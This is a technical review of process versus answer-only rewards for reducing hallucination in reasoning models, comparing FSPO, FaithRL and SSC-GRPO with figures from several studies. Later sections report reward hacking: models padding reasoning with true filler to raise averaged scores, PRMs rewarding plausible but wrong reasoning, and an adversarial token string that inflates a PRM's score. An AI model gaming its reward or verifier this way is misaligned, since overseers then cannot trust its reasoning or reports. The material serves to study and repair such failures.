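Nie and colleagues provide better evidence because they trained the models themselves. They trained each of three small reasoning models with GRPO on 8,000 questions, supplying the relevant text and rewarding only correct answers. They then tested the models on five sets of questions with source text. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether each answer was faithful to the source. The results after training are averages over five runs.

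| Model | Faithful answers before | Faithful answers after | Match with reference answer (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 77.3% | 44.9 → 38.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3% | 80.0% | 60.2 → 63.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 81.8% | 69.3 → 69.9 |

For the first model, the share of unfaithful answers fell from 33.8% to 22.7%. For Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 9.9% to 18.2%. The change for Qwen3-0.6B was smaller than the typical variation between runs. The model that started with the highest share improved and the one that started with the lowest got worse, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

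Part of the decline in Qwen3-1.7B may come from responses being cut off at the token limit. During training, its responses averaged 1,805 tokens, close to the limit of 2,048. If its test responses were similarly long, some would have ended before giving an answer. However, the F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, rose slightly. Widespread truncation should have lowered it, so truncation is probably not the whole explanation.

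The F1 score also makes the result for the 1.5-billion-parameter model harder to interpret, because the model's answers became more faithful but matched the reference less closely. The answers might simply have been longer. "It reaches the sea in Egypt" gets an F1 score of only 0.29 if the reference answer is "Egypt", although both are right. Another possibility is that the model may have made more statements that the source supported but that didn't answer the question.

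On the questions about news articles, Nie and colleagues found that this model's answers became more faithful during training, while fewer of its chains of thought were entirely faithful. One would expect this if the reward improved the answers it measured but did nothing to keep the reasoning faithful. But longer chains are also less likely to be entirely faithful, even if each sentence is as reliable as before. They report the share of unsupported sentences for the original model and for their own step-level method, but not for the answer-only version, so it isn't clear how much of the decline comes from length.

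Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unsupported sentences, to show that false steps matter even when the final answer is right. After answer-only training, the share of these questions answered faithfully rose from 41% to 53% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 52% to 62% for Qwen3-1.7B. They stress that both trained models still failed often, but the results don't show that answer-only training made this weakness worse.

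They don't show much improvement either. For each case, the researchers wrote five questions and kept the one the original model got wrong most often. This selection lowers the original model's score, so almost any change to the model would seem to help.

On tests without source text, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 45.9% to 50.9% on HaluEval-QA, about the level of guessing, and fell from 34.6% to 33.3% on TruthfulQA. Neither result suggests a large change in factual hallucination. Answer-only training can reduce faithfulness hallucination in some models and increase it in others, so comparisons with a process reward need to include the original model's score.

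### Can a single score carry enough information?

Even if answer-only rewards sometimes do harm, training may not need a judgment of every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes is not much harder statistically than learning from step scores.

Their argument starts from a response with H steps, each of which has a true value. Process supervision reveals all the values, and outcome supervision reveals only their sum. With enough responses, a reward model can recover much of the missing detail. If two responses differ in a single step and one scores 2 points less, that step must be worth 2 points less. Jia and colleagues fit a model whose step scores add up to the observed totals, then use it as a process reward. The error in its estimate of how well a policy performs is at most of the order of

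H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N),

where N is the number of scored responses, M is the number of candidate reward models and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. C measures how poorly the data cover the steps that the policy might take. For a fixed error, N grows with the cube of H, so twice as many steps could require eight times as many responses. This is what the theorem means by "not much harder": the extra cost grows polynomially rather than exponentially.

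The result also covers preference rewards, provided people choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model and the underlying scores are sums of step values. If labelers noticed every false sentence and marked the response down for each one, comparisons of whole responses could in principle teach a reward model which sentences were false. This would help explain why DeepMind's outcome reward model learned to recognize wrong steps without any step labels.

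The assumption about sums is the main obstacle to applying the theorem to hallucination. A false sentence that leaves the answer unchanged doesn't affect an answer-only reward, so no amount of data could show that the sentence is false. The theorem would still hold if the goal were to produce right answers, but then the false sentence would have a true value of zero. A similar lack of information about truth may explain why the segment rewards that Yin and colleagues learned from ordinary preferences didn't improve truthfulness.

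Jia and colleagues also assume that the true reward is among the candidates. Their bound further requires the data to cover the relevant steps from a given position, which is normally much easier than covering entire responses. In language models, however, the position is usually defined as all the text so far, so covering the last step from its position means covering the entire response. Outcome supervision may still be no harder than process supervision, but both could need an enormous amount of data.

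Monte Carlo labels rate a step by how often a model succeeds when it continues from that step. Jia and colleagues show that using these labels can lead to poor results, and that it is better to use the step's advantage, which is how much the step changes the expected success rate. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time both before and after writing a false sentence. The sentence gets a label of 0.9 based on the success rate, but 0 based on the advantage. Using the advantage avoids rewarding the sentence, but neither label penalizes it. To discourage it, the reward has to include a judgment of whether the sentence is true.

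## Rewarding each reasoning sentence for factual support

Li and Ng's method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), checks each sentence of a model's reasoning against evidence and trains the model to make that sentence more or less likely depending on the result. In their own tests, models trained this way hallucinated far less than before. Two other teams have since compared FSPO with GRPO using an answer-only reward, and they found that FSPO had a smaller advantage and sometimes did worse than GRPO.

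None of the three teams trained a model with a preference reward, so all the results below compare a process reward with an answer-only reward.

### How FSPO assigns credit

FSPO needs questions that come with evidence, such as Wikipedia passages. The model writes a group of responses to each question (eight in Li and Ng's experiments), and training then proceeds in four stages.

1. **Sentence scores.** A program splits the reasoning into sentences. A verifier gives each sentence +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. Remarks such as "Wait" should score 0.
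2. **Total reward.** Each response earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus the average of its sentence scores. The total can range from −1 to 2.
3. **Advantage.** GRPO compares the totals within the group and gives each response an advantage A in the usual way.
4. **Adjustment.** If a sentence's score and the response's advantage have opposite signs, FSPO reverses the advantage for that sentence. Otherwise it leaves the advantage alone.

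Suppose a response has an advantage of +1 and its three sentences score +1, 0 and −1. The sentences then receive +1, +1 and −1. If the response has an advantage of −0.5 instead, they receive +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The rule therefore amounts to

- supported sentence: |A|
- neutral sentence: A
- contradicted sentence: −|A|

Training never lowers the probability of a supported sentence, however bad the rest of the response is, and never raises the probability of a contradicted one. Only neutral sentences become more or less likely depending on how good the whole response is.

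The four invented rollouts about the river that flows through Cairo show what this does within a group. In the table, all their sentences count as reasoning, and the verifier is assumed to have evidence on both the Nile and the Niger and to make no mistakes.

| Rollout | Final answer | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage of each sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egypt | 2.00 | +1.35 | +1.35, +1.35 |
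| 2 (with the Atlas sentence) | Egypt | 1.33 | +0.58 | +0.58, −0.58, +0.58 |
| 3 | Libya | 0.00 | −0.96 | +0.96, −0.96 |
| 4 (about the Niger) | Nigeria | 0.00 | −0.96 | −0.96, +0.96 |

Training now discourages the claim that the Nile rises in the Atlas Mountains, which an answer-only reward would have reinforced. It also encourages the true opening sentence of rollout 3, even though the answer that follows is wrong.

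The size of the update is harder to justify. The first three rollouts all open with "The Nile flows through Cairo", which gets +1.35, +0.58 and +0.96 respectively. It gets more in rollout 3, which ends with the answer Libya, than in rollout 2, which ends with Egypt, because |A| measures how far a response is from the group average in either direction.

### When the signal is missing or wrong

FSPO gives no signal when a response's advantage is zero, because reversing the sign of zero changes nothing. For example, in a group with reward totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the two middle responses have an advantage of zero. If one of them contained a correct answer, one supported sentence and one contradicted sentence, the contradicted sentence would not be penalized.

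When all eight responses give the same wrong answer, answer-only GRPO has no learning signal, but FSPO often does because the sentence scores can differ. Li and Ng write that a response containing a supported or contradicted sentence always provides a signal, and that this lets the model move away from a confidently wrong answer. But their theorem concerns a model that always produces the same wrong output. If that output includes the reasoning, all the total rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and FSPO has no signal either.

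A different objection is that a true sentence can still be useless. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *FaithRL* that checks on factual accuracy, including Li and Ng's, can reward a chain of correct statements that does not form a valid argument. In Rollout 4, for example, the statement that the Niger reaches the sea in Nigeria gets +0.96 because it is true, even though it answers the wrong question. In FSPO, the wrong answer lowers the total reward, but the sign reversal then makes the resulting negative advantage positive for every supported sentence, so a model that recites accurate facts and gets the answer wrong will learn to recite more of them.

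Gui and colleagues instead count only the evidence needed for the answer, and they shrink a sentence's advantage without changing its sign. Their rule still slightly reinforces an unsupported sentence in a good response, which is less than ideal, but it never rewards a supported sentence in a bad response.

Reversal also makes the verifier's mistakes more harmful. If the verifier wrongly marks a true sentence as contradicted in a response with an advantage of +1, the sentence's advantage goes from +1 to −1. Li and Ng used HHEM-2.1, a version of Vectara's classifier, as their verifier. Nie and colleagues later had master's students in AI check its verdicts sentence by sentence on 200 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. HHEM-2.1 had a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%. If those figures refer to unsupported sentences, about one flag in seven was wrong and the classifier missed about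 one unsupported sentence in six.

HHEM also gives a single score, while FSPO needs three labels, and Li and Ng don't explain how they converted the score into labels. A low score could mean that the evidence contradicts a sentence or only that it doesn't mention the subject. If "Wait, let me think again" gets a low score and the program treats that as a contradiction, training will suppress harmless remarks along with false ones.

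### Li and Ng's results

Li and Ng trained three models on about 8,500 mathematics problems and about 2,000 "multi-hop" questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They used the sentence scores only for the multi-hop questions. For the mathematics problems, which made up four-fifths of the training, they rewarded only the final answer.

The table shows the percentage of correct choices on HaluEval-QA and the percentage of truthful answers on TruthfulQA and HalluQA, a Chinese test with 450 questions.

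| Model | HaluEval-QA | TruthfulQA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 48.0 → 83.0 | 38.2 → 58.4 | 39.5 → 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.4 → 64.7 | 36.7 → 54.0 | 32.0 → 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.7 → 67.1 | 26.4 → 41.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 |

For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the share of wrong choices on HaluEval-QA fell from 52% to 17%, a 67% relative reduction. The trained model's 83% accuracy beat DeepSeek-V3 (70.6%) and OpenAI's o1 (70.2%). Training took about a day on four GPUs.

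These figures compare trained models with untrained ones, so they show the effect of the whole training program, not of the sentence scores alone. The same program raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500, even though it did not score individual sentences on mathematics problems, so ordinary reinforcement learning can evidently change this model a great deal. It may have taught the model to reason at length and to put its answer where the grader checks for it. Two of the three models also started well below 50% on a test with two options, which suggests that many of their original outputs were unusable rather than wrong.

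The comparison that matters appears only as training curves, for Qwen2.5-7B-Base on HaluEval-QA and MATH-500. Li and Ng trained three versions on the same mixture:

- GRPO with the answer reward alone
- GRPO with the answer reward plus the average sentence score, but no sign reversal
- full FSPO

FSPO finished above both other versions on both tests. The experiment is well designed because the middle version separates the effect of judging sentences from the effect of directing credit to them. But the paper doesn't report final scores for the two GRPO versions or any measure of variation between runs, and it leaves TruthfulQA and HalluQA out of this comparison. Its reported scores therefore don't show how much of the 35-point gain on HaluEval-QA would have come from answer-only training.

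Li and Ng also report that models trained with FSPO and GRPO wrote responses of similar length, but the FSPO responses had much higher factuality scores, so FSPO probably didn't just teach the model to write less. The scores are weaker evidence that the reasoning became more accurate, because FSPO trains the model to raise them. In another test, FSPO also improved on Reinforce++, another reinforcement learning algorithm, so any benefit doesn't seem to depend on GRPO.

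When Li and Ng varied the number of multi-hop questions used in training, accuracy on HaluEval-QA improved up to 2,000 questions, but the results with 4,000 and 8,000 were mediocre. They present this as a sign that FSPO needs little data, but it could also mean that sentence rewards stop helping, or start to do harm, once they make up a larger part of the training.

### A re-run on Qwen3 and Llama 3 models

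In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) re-ran FSPO and answer-only GRPO as baselines for their own method, which scores a sentence by its agreement with other rollouts. They largely followed Li and Ng's setup, with 2,000 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and 8,200 mathematics problems. They report using identical settings for all methods and averaging two evaluations of each model.

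| Model | Test | Untrained | GRPO | FSPO | FSPO minus GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | HaluEval-QA | 48.0 | 51.1 | 54.3 | +3.2 |
| | TruthfulQA | 18.5 | 19.6 | 18.7 | −0.9 |
| | HotpotQA | 9.1 | 9.7 | 10.9 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | HaluEval-QA | 65.0 | 69.8 | 73.4 | +3.6 |
| | TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 54.5 | 49.1 | −5.4 |
| | HotpotQA | 16.4 | 17.8 | 18.7 | +0.9 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | HaluEval-QA | 65.3 | 69.8 | 68.9 | −0.9 |
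| | TruthfulQA | 35.5 | 40.3 | 41.1 | +0.9 |
| | HotpotQA | 15.7 | 23.8 | 25.2 | +1.4 |

FSPO did better than GRPO in six of the nine comparisons, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. It did worse in the other three, including by 5.4 points on TruthfulQA for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Across all nine, FSPO's average lead was about 0.5 points.

Both methods improved on the untrained model in every row. The average gain was 4.6 points with FSPO and 4.1 with GRPO, so answer-only training with GRPO achieved about nine-tenths of FSPO's gain. Comparing FSPO only with the untrained models, as Li and Ng's main table does, would credit the sentence rewards with the whole gain.

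The total gains were also far smaller in the re-run than in Li and Ng's study. Both studies' Qwen base models started at 48.0% on HaluEval-QA, but FSPO added 35 points in the original and 6 in the re-run. The Llama results suggest one reason. Hu and colleagues' untrained Llama 3 model scored 65.3%, while Li and Ng's untrained Llama 3.1 model, a slightly newer version of the same size, scored 36.7% and reached 67.1% after FSPO. The newer version is unlikely to be so much worse at choosing between two answers. The prompts or the grading probably differed, and much of Li and Ng's 30-point gain probably came from making the model's outputs usable.

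Some of the gaps between FSPO and GRPO could be due to chance. HaluEval-QA has 10,000 questions, so if Hu and colleagues used all of them, sampling error alone can't explain leads of 3 or 4 points. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions. If two scores near 50% are treated as separate samples, the standard error of their difference is about 2.5 points, so the 5.4-point deficit is a little over two standard errors. With nine comparisons, a gap that large arising by chance is not very surprising. Hu and colleagues evaluated each model twice but don't report repeating the training, so any of the gaps might shrink or change sign with another training run.

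### A re-run on three small reasoning models

Nie and colleagues also used FSPO and answer-only GRPO as baselines. They tested whether answers were faithful to supplied source text, using the same five question sets and three models as in their comparison of GRPO with the untrained models.

| Model | Faithful answers, untrained | Faithful answers, GRPO | Faithful answers, FSPO | F1, GRPO | F1, FSPO |
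|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 77.3% | 69.5% | 38.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 63.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 81.8% | 90.2% | 69.9 | 69.5 |

FSPO produced fewer faithful answers than GRPO for the first model, slightly more for the second and many more for the third. For each model, the difference was in the same direction on all five question sets. The gaps for the first and third models were much larger than the typical variation of 1 to 2 points over the five runs.

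FSPO's margin over GRPO varies mostly because GRPO's results vary. Compared with the untrained models, GRPO changed the share of faithful answers by +11.1, −1.3 and −8.3 points, while FSPO changed it by +3.3, +0.4 and +0.1. FSPO leads by 8.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B because GRPO made that model less faithful, while FSPO left it almost unchanged. A developer could truthfully report that FSPO cut unfaithful answers on this model by 46% relative to GRPO, from 18.2% to 9.8%, but the reduction relative to the untrained model is only about 1%.

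Avoiding damage is still useful, because developers use reinforcement learning for other reasons and don't want it to increase hallucination. But if GRPO declined on this model partly because responses were cut off at the token limit, FSPO may lead partly because its responses were shorter. Nie and colleagues don't report the length of FSPO's responses.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO's answers were more often faithful to the source, but FSPO's matched the reference answers much better. If GRPO's answers contained more supported but irrelevant statements, its lead in faithfulness overstates its value to a user.

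FSPO did worse than GRPO on the questions that GPT-5.2 wrote around unsupported sentences in the original models' reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 44% of them faithfully after FSPO and 53% after GRPO, and for Qwen3-1.7B the figures were 54% and 62%. This is surprising, since FSPO is meant to correct such sentences. However, selecting questions that the original models often got wrong disadvantages any method that changes a model little, and FSPO seems to have changed these models' faithfulness less than GRPO did.

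Only the 1.5-billion-parameter model was tested without source text. It scored 37.1% on TruthfulQA and 48.9% on HaluEval-QA when trained with FSPO, compared with 33.3% and 50.9% when trained with GRPO. Both HaluEval-QA scores are about what guessing would achieve. For the Qwen models in Hu and colleagues' re-run, FSPO did better than GRPO on HaluEval-QA but worse on TruthfulQA.

### Why the results differ

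The base model makes a difference. Nie and colleagues used the same data and tests for all three models, yet the gap between FSPO and GRPO ranged from −7.8 to +8.4 points. One possible reason is that training for correct answers also teaches a model to use the source if it didn't do so reliably before, while a model that already did has little left to learn and more to lose.

The training data also differed. About a fifth of the questions in Li and Ng's original study and in Hu and colleagues' re-run came with evidence for the verifier. Nie and colleagues trained on 8,000 multi-hop questions and no mathematics, so the sentence scores affected every update. Li and Ng got mediocre results with 8,000 such questions, so Nie and colleagues may have tested FSPO under conditions that don't suit it. But the mixture of questions can't explain why Hu and colleagues found much smaller gains than Li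 and Ng, because the two studies used almost the same mixture.

The two experiments also differ in whether the model was given the evidence. Li and Ng's prompt for knowledge questions includes the question but has no place for the passages, so apparently only the verifier received them. The model had to recall facts from memory and was rewarded for recalling them correctly. Nie and colleagues changed the prompt to give the model the passages too. A model can then earn a high sentence score by restating the passages, which is much easier and teaches it less about which of its recalled facts are reliable. The original version targets factual hallucination and the re-run targets faithfulness hallucination, so their results could differ without either being wrong.

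Nie and colleagues may also have tested a weaker method than the one Li and Ng proposed. They write that FSPO provides "only a coarse, global CoT score" and scores steps with "average pooling". This describes the averaged sentence score in the total reward but omits the sign reversal. If their code matches this description, they tested Li and Ng's middle version, GRPO with averaged sentence scores, which did worse than full FSPO in the original curves. But they refer elsewhere to FSPO's fine-grained rewards, so the description may just be imprecise.

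The type of test also seems to matter. In Hu and colleagues' results, FSPO beat GRPO for all three models on HotpotQA, two on HaluEval-QA and only one on TruthfulQA. HotpotQA also supplied the training questions. Checking sentences against encyclopedia passages should help most with encyclopedic facts. Passages about the people or places in a training question may not expose the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests.

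Mathematics scores roughly show how much these comparisons vary for reasons unrelated to hallucination. On MATH-500, FSPO beat GRPO in Li and Ng's curves. In the re-runs, it trailed GRPO by 1.2 to 1.4 points for all three of Hu and colleagues' models and led by 3.4 points for Nie and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose training in this comparison included no mathematics. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the gaps in the re-runs may be due to chance.

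Li and Ng had reason to want FSPO to beat GRPO. The other two teams wanted their own methods to beat both, and had no obvious reason to favor either baseline. But researchers usually put more effort into their own method. Hu and colleagues, for example, chose two of their method's settings by comparing scores on the same mathematics tests that they report as results. FSPO has more parts to get right than GRPO, including the verifier, the sentence splitting and the conversion of scores into labels, so careless treatment would probably hurt it more. The re-runs may therefore understate FSPO somewhat. They are still the better guide to what another developer would get by switching from answer-only GRPO, because they include scores for both methods side by side. They suggest a gain of a few points at most on factual tests, with a real chance of none.

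## How step-level rewards fail and how they have been repaired

When every supported sentence earns a reward, a model can learn to pad its reasoning with true sentences that don't help it answer the question. Nie and colleagues give an example from training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with sentence rewards. Asked which film, *Wild City* or *Codine*, has the director who was born earlier, the model repeats over and over in its chain of thought that Henri Colpi directed *Codine* and Ringo Lam directed *Wild City*, often adding that this "aligns with" the information provided. It mentions the two birth dates once, mistaking Colpi's for the start of his career, and never compares them.

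The incentive to pad depends on how a method combines the sentence scores. FSPO adds their average to the reward, so true filler dilutes an error. Three supported sentences and one contradicted sentence average 0.5. If the model adds 16 true restatements of the source, the average rises to 0.9, even though the false sentence remains. A reward based on the lowest step score removes this incentive, because filler can't raise the minimum. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists PURE, a method of this kind, among those that suppress reward hacking.

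### Penalties for repetition

Nie and colleagues instead keep a separate reward for each sentence and reduce it when the sentence adds nothing. They call their method FaithRL. (Gui and colleagues gave a different method the same name.) It scores the chain of thought as follows:

- If the final answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1.
- If the final answer is right, an unsupported sentence gets −1 and a supported one gets +1, minus any penalty for redundancy.

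A small language model detects redundancy by measuring how similar each sentence is in meaning to the earlier ones. If a supported sentence is nearly the same as an earlier one, its reward drops by 0.2. The next sentence that repeats the same earlier sentence loses 0.4, and so on, until the fifth repeat earns nothing. Another penalty applies when too many phrases in the chain of thought recur word for word.

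Training subtracts the average reward of all tokens in the group, so a sentence with zero reward becomes less likely whenever that average is positive. A model might still avoid the penalty, because the program compares each sentence only with the most similar earlier one. If each new paraphrase is closest to the previous paraphrase rather than to the original, the count never rises above one, and every paraphrase keeps a reward of 0.8.

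The −1 for a wrong answer also keeps FaithRL from reinforcing true sentences that pad a wrong response, which FSPO does reinforce. However, it penalizes sound reasoning that comes before a late mistake.

### Restarting at the first unsupported sentence

To protect the sound part of a response, FaithRL cuts the response just before a sentence the verifier finds unsupported and has the model write a new continuation. Training uses both the original and the new version.

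Suppose the original version earns a total reward of R and the new one earns R′. These can be written as

R = (R + R′)/2 − (R′ − R)/2

R′ = (R + R′)/2 + (R′ − R)/2.

The shared opening appears in both versions, so on average it receives (R + R′)/2, while each continuation receives its own version's reward. If the original answer is wrong (−1) and the new one is right (+1), the opening averages 0 instead of the −1 it would have received from the original alone. The original continuation gets −1 and the new one gets +1. However, the −1 applies to every sentence after the cut in the original, including any true ones that followed the unsupported sentence.

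Resampling alone would not penalize a false sentence that leaves the answer unchanged. In the invented example about the river through Cairo, a program could cut rollout 2 just before the claim about the Atlas Mountains, and the new continuation might go straight to "It reaches the sea in Egypt." An answer-only reward would treat the two versions equally because both give the right answer. The new version would score higher only because FaithRL also scores each sentence.

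The second attempt often fails too. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the second attempt received a higher reward than the first in 83% of cases, but 61% of second attempts still contained an unsupported sentence, compared with 88% of first attempts.

### How much each repair contributes

Nie and colleagues removed parts of FaithRL one at a time and retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table gives averages over their five sets of questions with source text.

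| Version | Faithful answers | Match with reference answer (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| GRPO with an answer-only reward | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| Full FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Without the penalty for similar sentences | 77.9% | 61.1 |
| Without the penalty for repeated phrases | 74.1% | 54.7 |
| Without resampling | 67.2% | 54.3 |

Without resampling, the sentence rewards left the model only one point more faithful than before training, and ten points less faithful than the model trained with GRPO. They improved its F1 score by more than nine points. Resampling therefore seems to account for most of the gain in faithfulness. Nie and colleagues did not try resampling with an answer-only reward, so their results don't show how much the sentence rewards add to resampling.

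Full FaithRL produced more faithful answers than GRPO for all three models, by 2.5 points for this model, 3.5 for Qwen3-0.6B and 9.7 for Qwen3-1.7B. It improved on the untrained models by 13.6, 2.2 and 1.3 points, respectively. As with FSPO, the largest lead over GRPO was on a model that GRPO had made less faithful.

A simpler outcome-based method avoided that damage in Qwen3-1.7B. Nie and colleagues had each model write 16 responses to every training question, then trained it to imitate the ones with correct answers. With this method, 91.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were faithful, compared with 91.5% with FaithRL and 81.8% with GRPO, so training on correct answers doesn't have to make this model less faithful. FaithRL still had the higher F1 score, 73.7 against 69.0, and it did far better on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where only 69.7% of answers were faithful after imitation training.

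FaithRL also reduced the share of unsupported sentences in the reasoning. On questions about news articles, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's share fell from 21.0% to 7.5% in responses with correct answers, a 64% relative reduction from the untrained model, and from 40.6% to 13.9% in other responses. For Qwen3-1.7B, the corresponding drops were from 8.3% to 5.4% and from 19.7% to 11.5%. Nie and colleagues give no matching figures for GRPO, so the reduction relative to answer-only training is unknown.

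### When the verifier is wrong

All these results depend on the verifier. Nie and colleagues normally used HHEM-2.1, Vectara's classifier, but also trained versions of FaithRL with Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model, as the verifier. The table gives the share of faithful answers.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | FaithRL with Qwen3-8B | FaithRL with HHEM-2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 77.3% | 76.4% | 79.8% |
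| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3% | 80.0% | 76.1% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 81.8% | 83.4% | 91.5% |

With Qwen3-8B as the verifier, FaithRL did worse than GRPO on two of the three models, and it left two of the three less faithful than before training. The choice of verifier can therefore determine whether a process reward beats an outcome reward, and whether it helps at all. Nie and colleagues don't report Qwen3-8B's error rates, so it's hard to say which kind of verifier error caused the harm.

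The FaithRL paper compared the verifiers and several penalty settings on the same test questions it used for its main results. Choosing the best combination this way probably makes FaithRL look slightly better than it would on new questions.

### Checking steps without outside evidence

HHEM needs a source text, which many questions don't have. Hu and colleagues replace the source with the model's other attempts at the same question. Their method, Step-Level Self-Consistency Group Relative Policy Optimization (SSC-GRPO), uses the model being trained as the judge. For each step, the model classifies the reasoning in every other attempt as supporting the step (+1), contradicting it (−1) or doing neither (0).

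The step's consistency score is the sum of these verdicts, each multiplied by 0.8 if the other rollout reached the right answer and by 0.2 if it didn't. SSC-GRPO then multiplies the response's ordinary advantage by a weight for each step. When the advantage is positive, the weight is

1 + 0.05 × z,

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the step's score exceeds the average for that response. When the advantage is negative, the plus sign becomes a minus, so that consistent steps lose less. The weight always stays between 0.8 and 1.2.

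Rollout 2 from the river example, which has an advantage of +1 under an answer-only reward, shows how small the adjustment is:

| Sentence | Consistency score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The Nile flows through Cairo. | 0.8 | +1.06 |
| It rises in the Atlas Mountains. | 0 | +0.94 |
| It reaches the sea in Egypt. | 0.4 | +1.00 |

The false sentence scores 0 because no other rollout mentions where the river rises, but training still reinforces it almost as strongly as the true sentences. FSPO would have penalized it instead, provided its verifier had the right evidence.

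The adjustment worked better when it was small. When Hu and colleagues raised the factor from 0.05 to 0.2 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.4% to 82.8%. When they removed both the factor and the limits on the weight, accuracy fell to 76.0%, below the untrained model's 78.0%.

SSC-GRPO is useful only if the model usually gets a fact right, so that its other attempts can expose a mistake. To test this, Hu and colleagues gave two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models 2,500 problems from a mathematics dataset. When the final answer was wrong, a much larger model looked for the step that made the reasoning go wrong. If that step was a factual error rather than a conflict with the problem or earlier steps, the larger model rewrote it as a standalone question for the original model. Nearly 70% of the hallucinations concerned facts that the model could state correctly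 in isolation. With a different judge, the figure was 59% on the same responses from one of the models.

These "facts" include arithmetic. In one of the paper's examples, a model lists the divisors of 220 correctly but adds them up to 304 instead of 284. A model that can redo a sum may not know the real date when it has invented one, so the 70% may not carry over to biographies or court cases. The test also gives the model a second attempt, so a model that slips at random will often be right the second time even if the surrounding text had nothing to do with the mistake.

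There is separate evidence that irrelevant text can mislead these models. When conditions that didn't affect the answer were added to school math problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1%.

SSC-GRPO beat answer-only GRPO by 0.6 to 2.6 points on all three hallucination tests for all three models that Hu and colleagues trained. The average lead was 1.4 points, compared with about 0.5 for FSPO in the same experiments. SSC-GRPO's gains are more consistent than FSPO's but still small. The paper emphasizes gains of 1.8, 1.0 and 1.5 points over SEED-GRPO, another reinforcement learning method, on averages that include mathematics tests. On the same averages, its gains over GRPO are 3.5, 1.7 and 2.3 points. About four-fifths of the 3.5-point gain comes from two competition tests with 30 problems each.

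The judge's mistakes may limit the gains. Hu and colleagues compared its labels on real rollouts with those from GPT-4.1. When the judge labeled one passage as supporting another, GPT-4.1's label matched at least 95% of the time. When it labeled a contradiction, the match rate was only 71% for the base model and 76% for the instruction-tuned one. On a standard set of short sentence pairs, by contrast, about 95% and 97% of the judge's contradiction labels were correct. Published accuracy on such sets is therefore a poor guide to a judge's performance on long reasoning.

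Consistency also misses errors that all the rollouts share. It can catch invented details, such as the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, because guesses tend to differ. But a common misconception may appear in every rollout, and the agreement would then count as support for it. If the misconception makes every answer wrong, the model learns nothing from the group. If some answers are right, the false step gets a little more credit in those responses than it would under ordinary GRPO.

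### High scores for wrong reasoning

A verifier that seems accurate on ordinary text can still fail once a model trains against it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a PRM that rewards plausible-looking steps may teach a model to sound correct while it becomes less reliable. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) produced this effect with publicly available PRMs for mathematics. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, using the PRM's score as the only reward. The scores rose above 0.9, but fewer than 4% of the final answers were right. The researchers attributed 43% of the increase in reward to stylistic shortcuts.

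The shortcut depended on the PRM. Training against one called Skywork produced elaborate but flawed reasoning, while training against Qwen's produced short text that avoided errors by containing almost nothing of substance. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward for the Qwen PRM, so padding couldn't raise it, but a nearly empty solution has few steps that could score badly.

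The two PRMs also missed different errors. When the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, Skywork's score usually dropped sharply, while Qwen's barely changed. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen's PRM caught some but missed many, and Skywork's penalties were weaker overall. Using both verifiers might therefore catch errors that either would miss alone, although a model could still learn to exploit errors that both miss.

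In another test, the researchers searched for strings of words and symbols that would raise the score of a flawed solution. With 100 tokens, they raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, typically with connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The same attack had little effect on the larger Skywork model and lowered Qwen's scores.

This was a severe test for a PRM, because the problems were probably too hard for such a small model and the reward included no check of the final answer. Adding that check closes the worst loopholes, since empty text and elaborate nonsense rarely reach the right answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* lists Posterior-GRPO, a method for programming tasks that rewards the reasoning only if the code works. FaithRL likewise gives positive sentence rewards only when the answer is right. But long factual text,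 such as a biography, has no final answer to check, so training on it depends much more on the verifier.

Rewarding visible reasoning may also make it look sound without making it so. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it keeps automated graders from seeing the chain of thought. However, Redwood Research noted in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that graders did see it during some of the training of recent OpenAI models.

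### Why DeepSeek set process rewards aside

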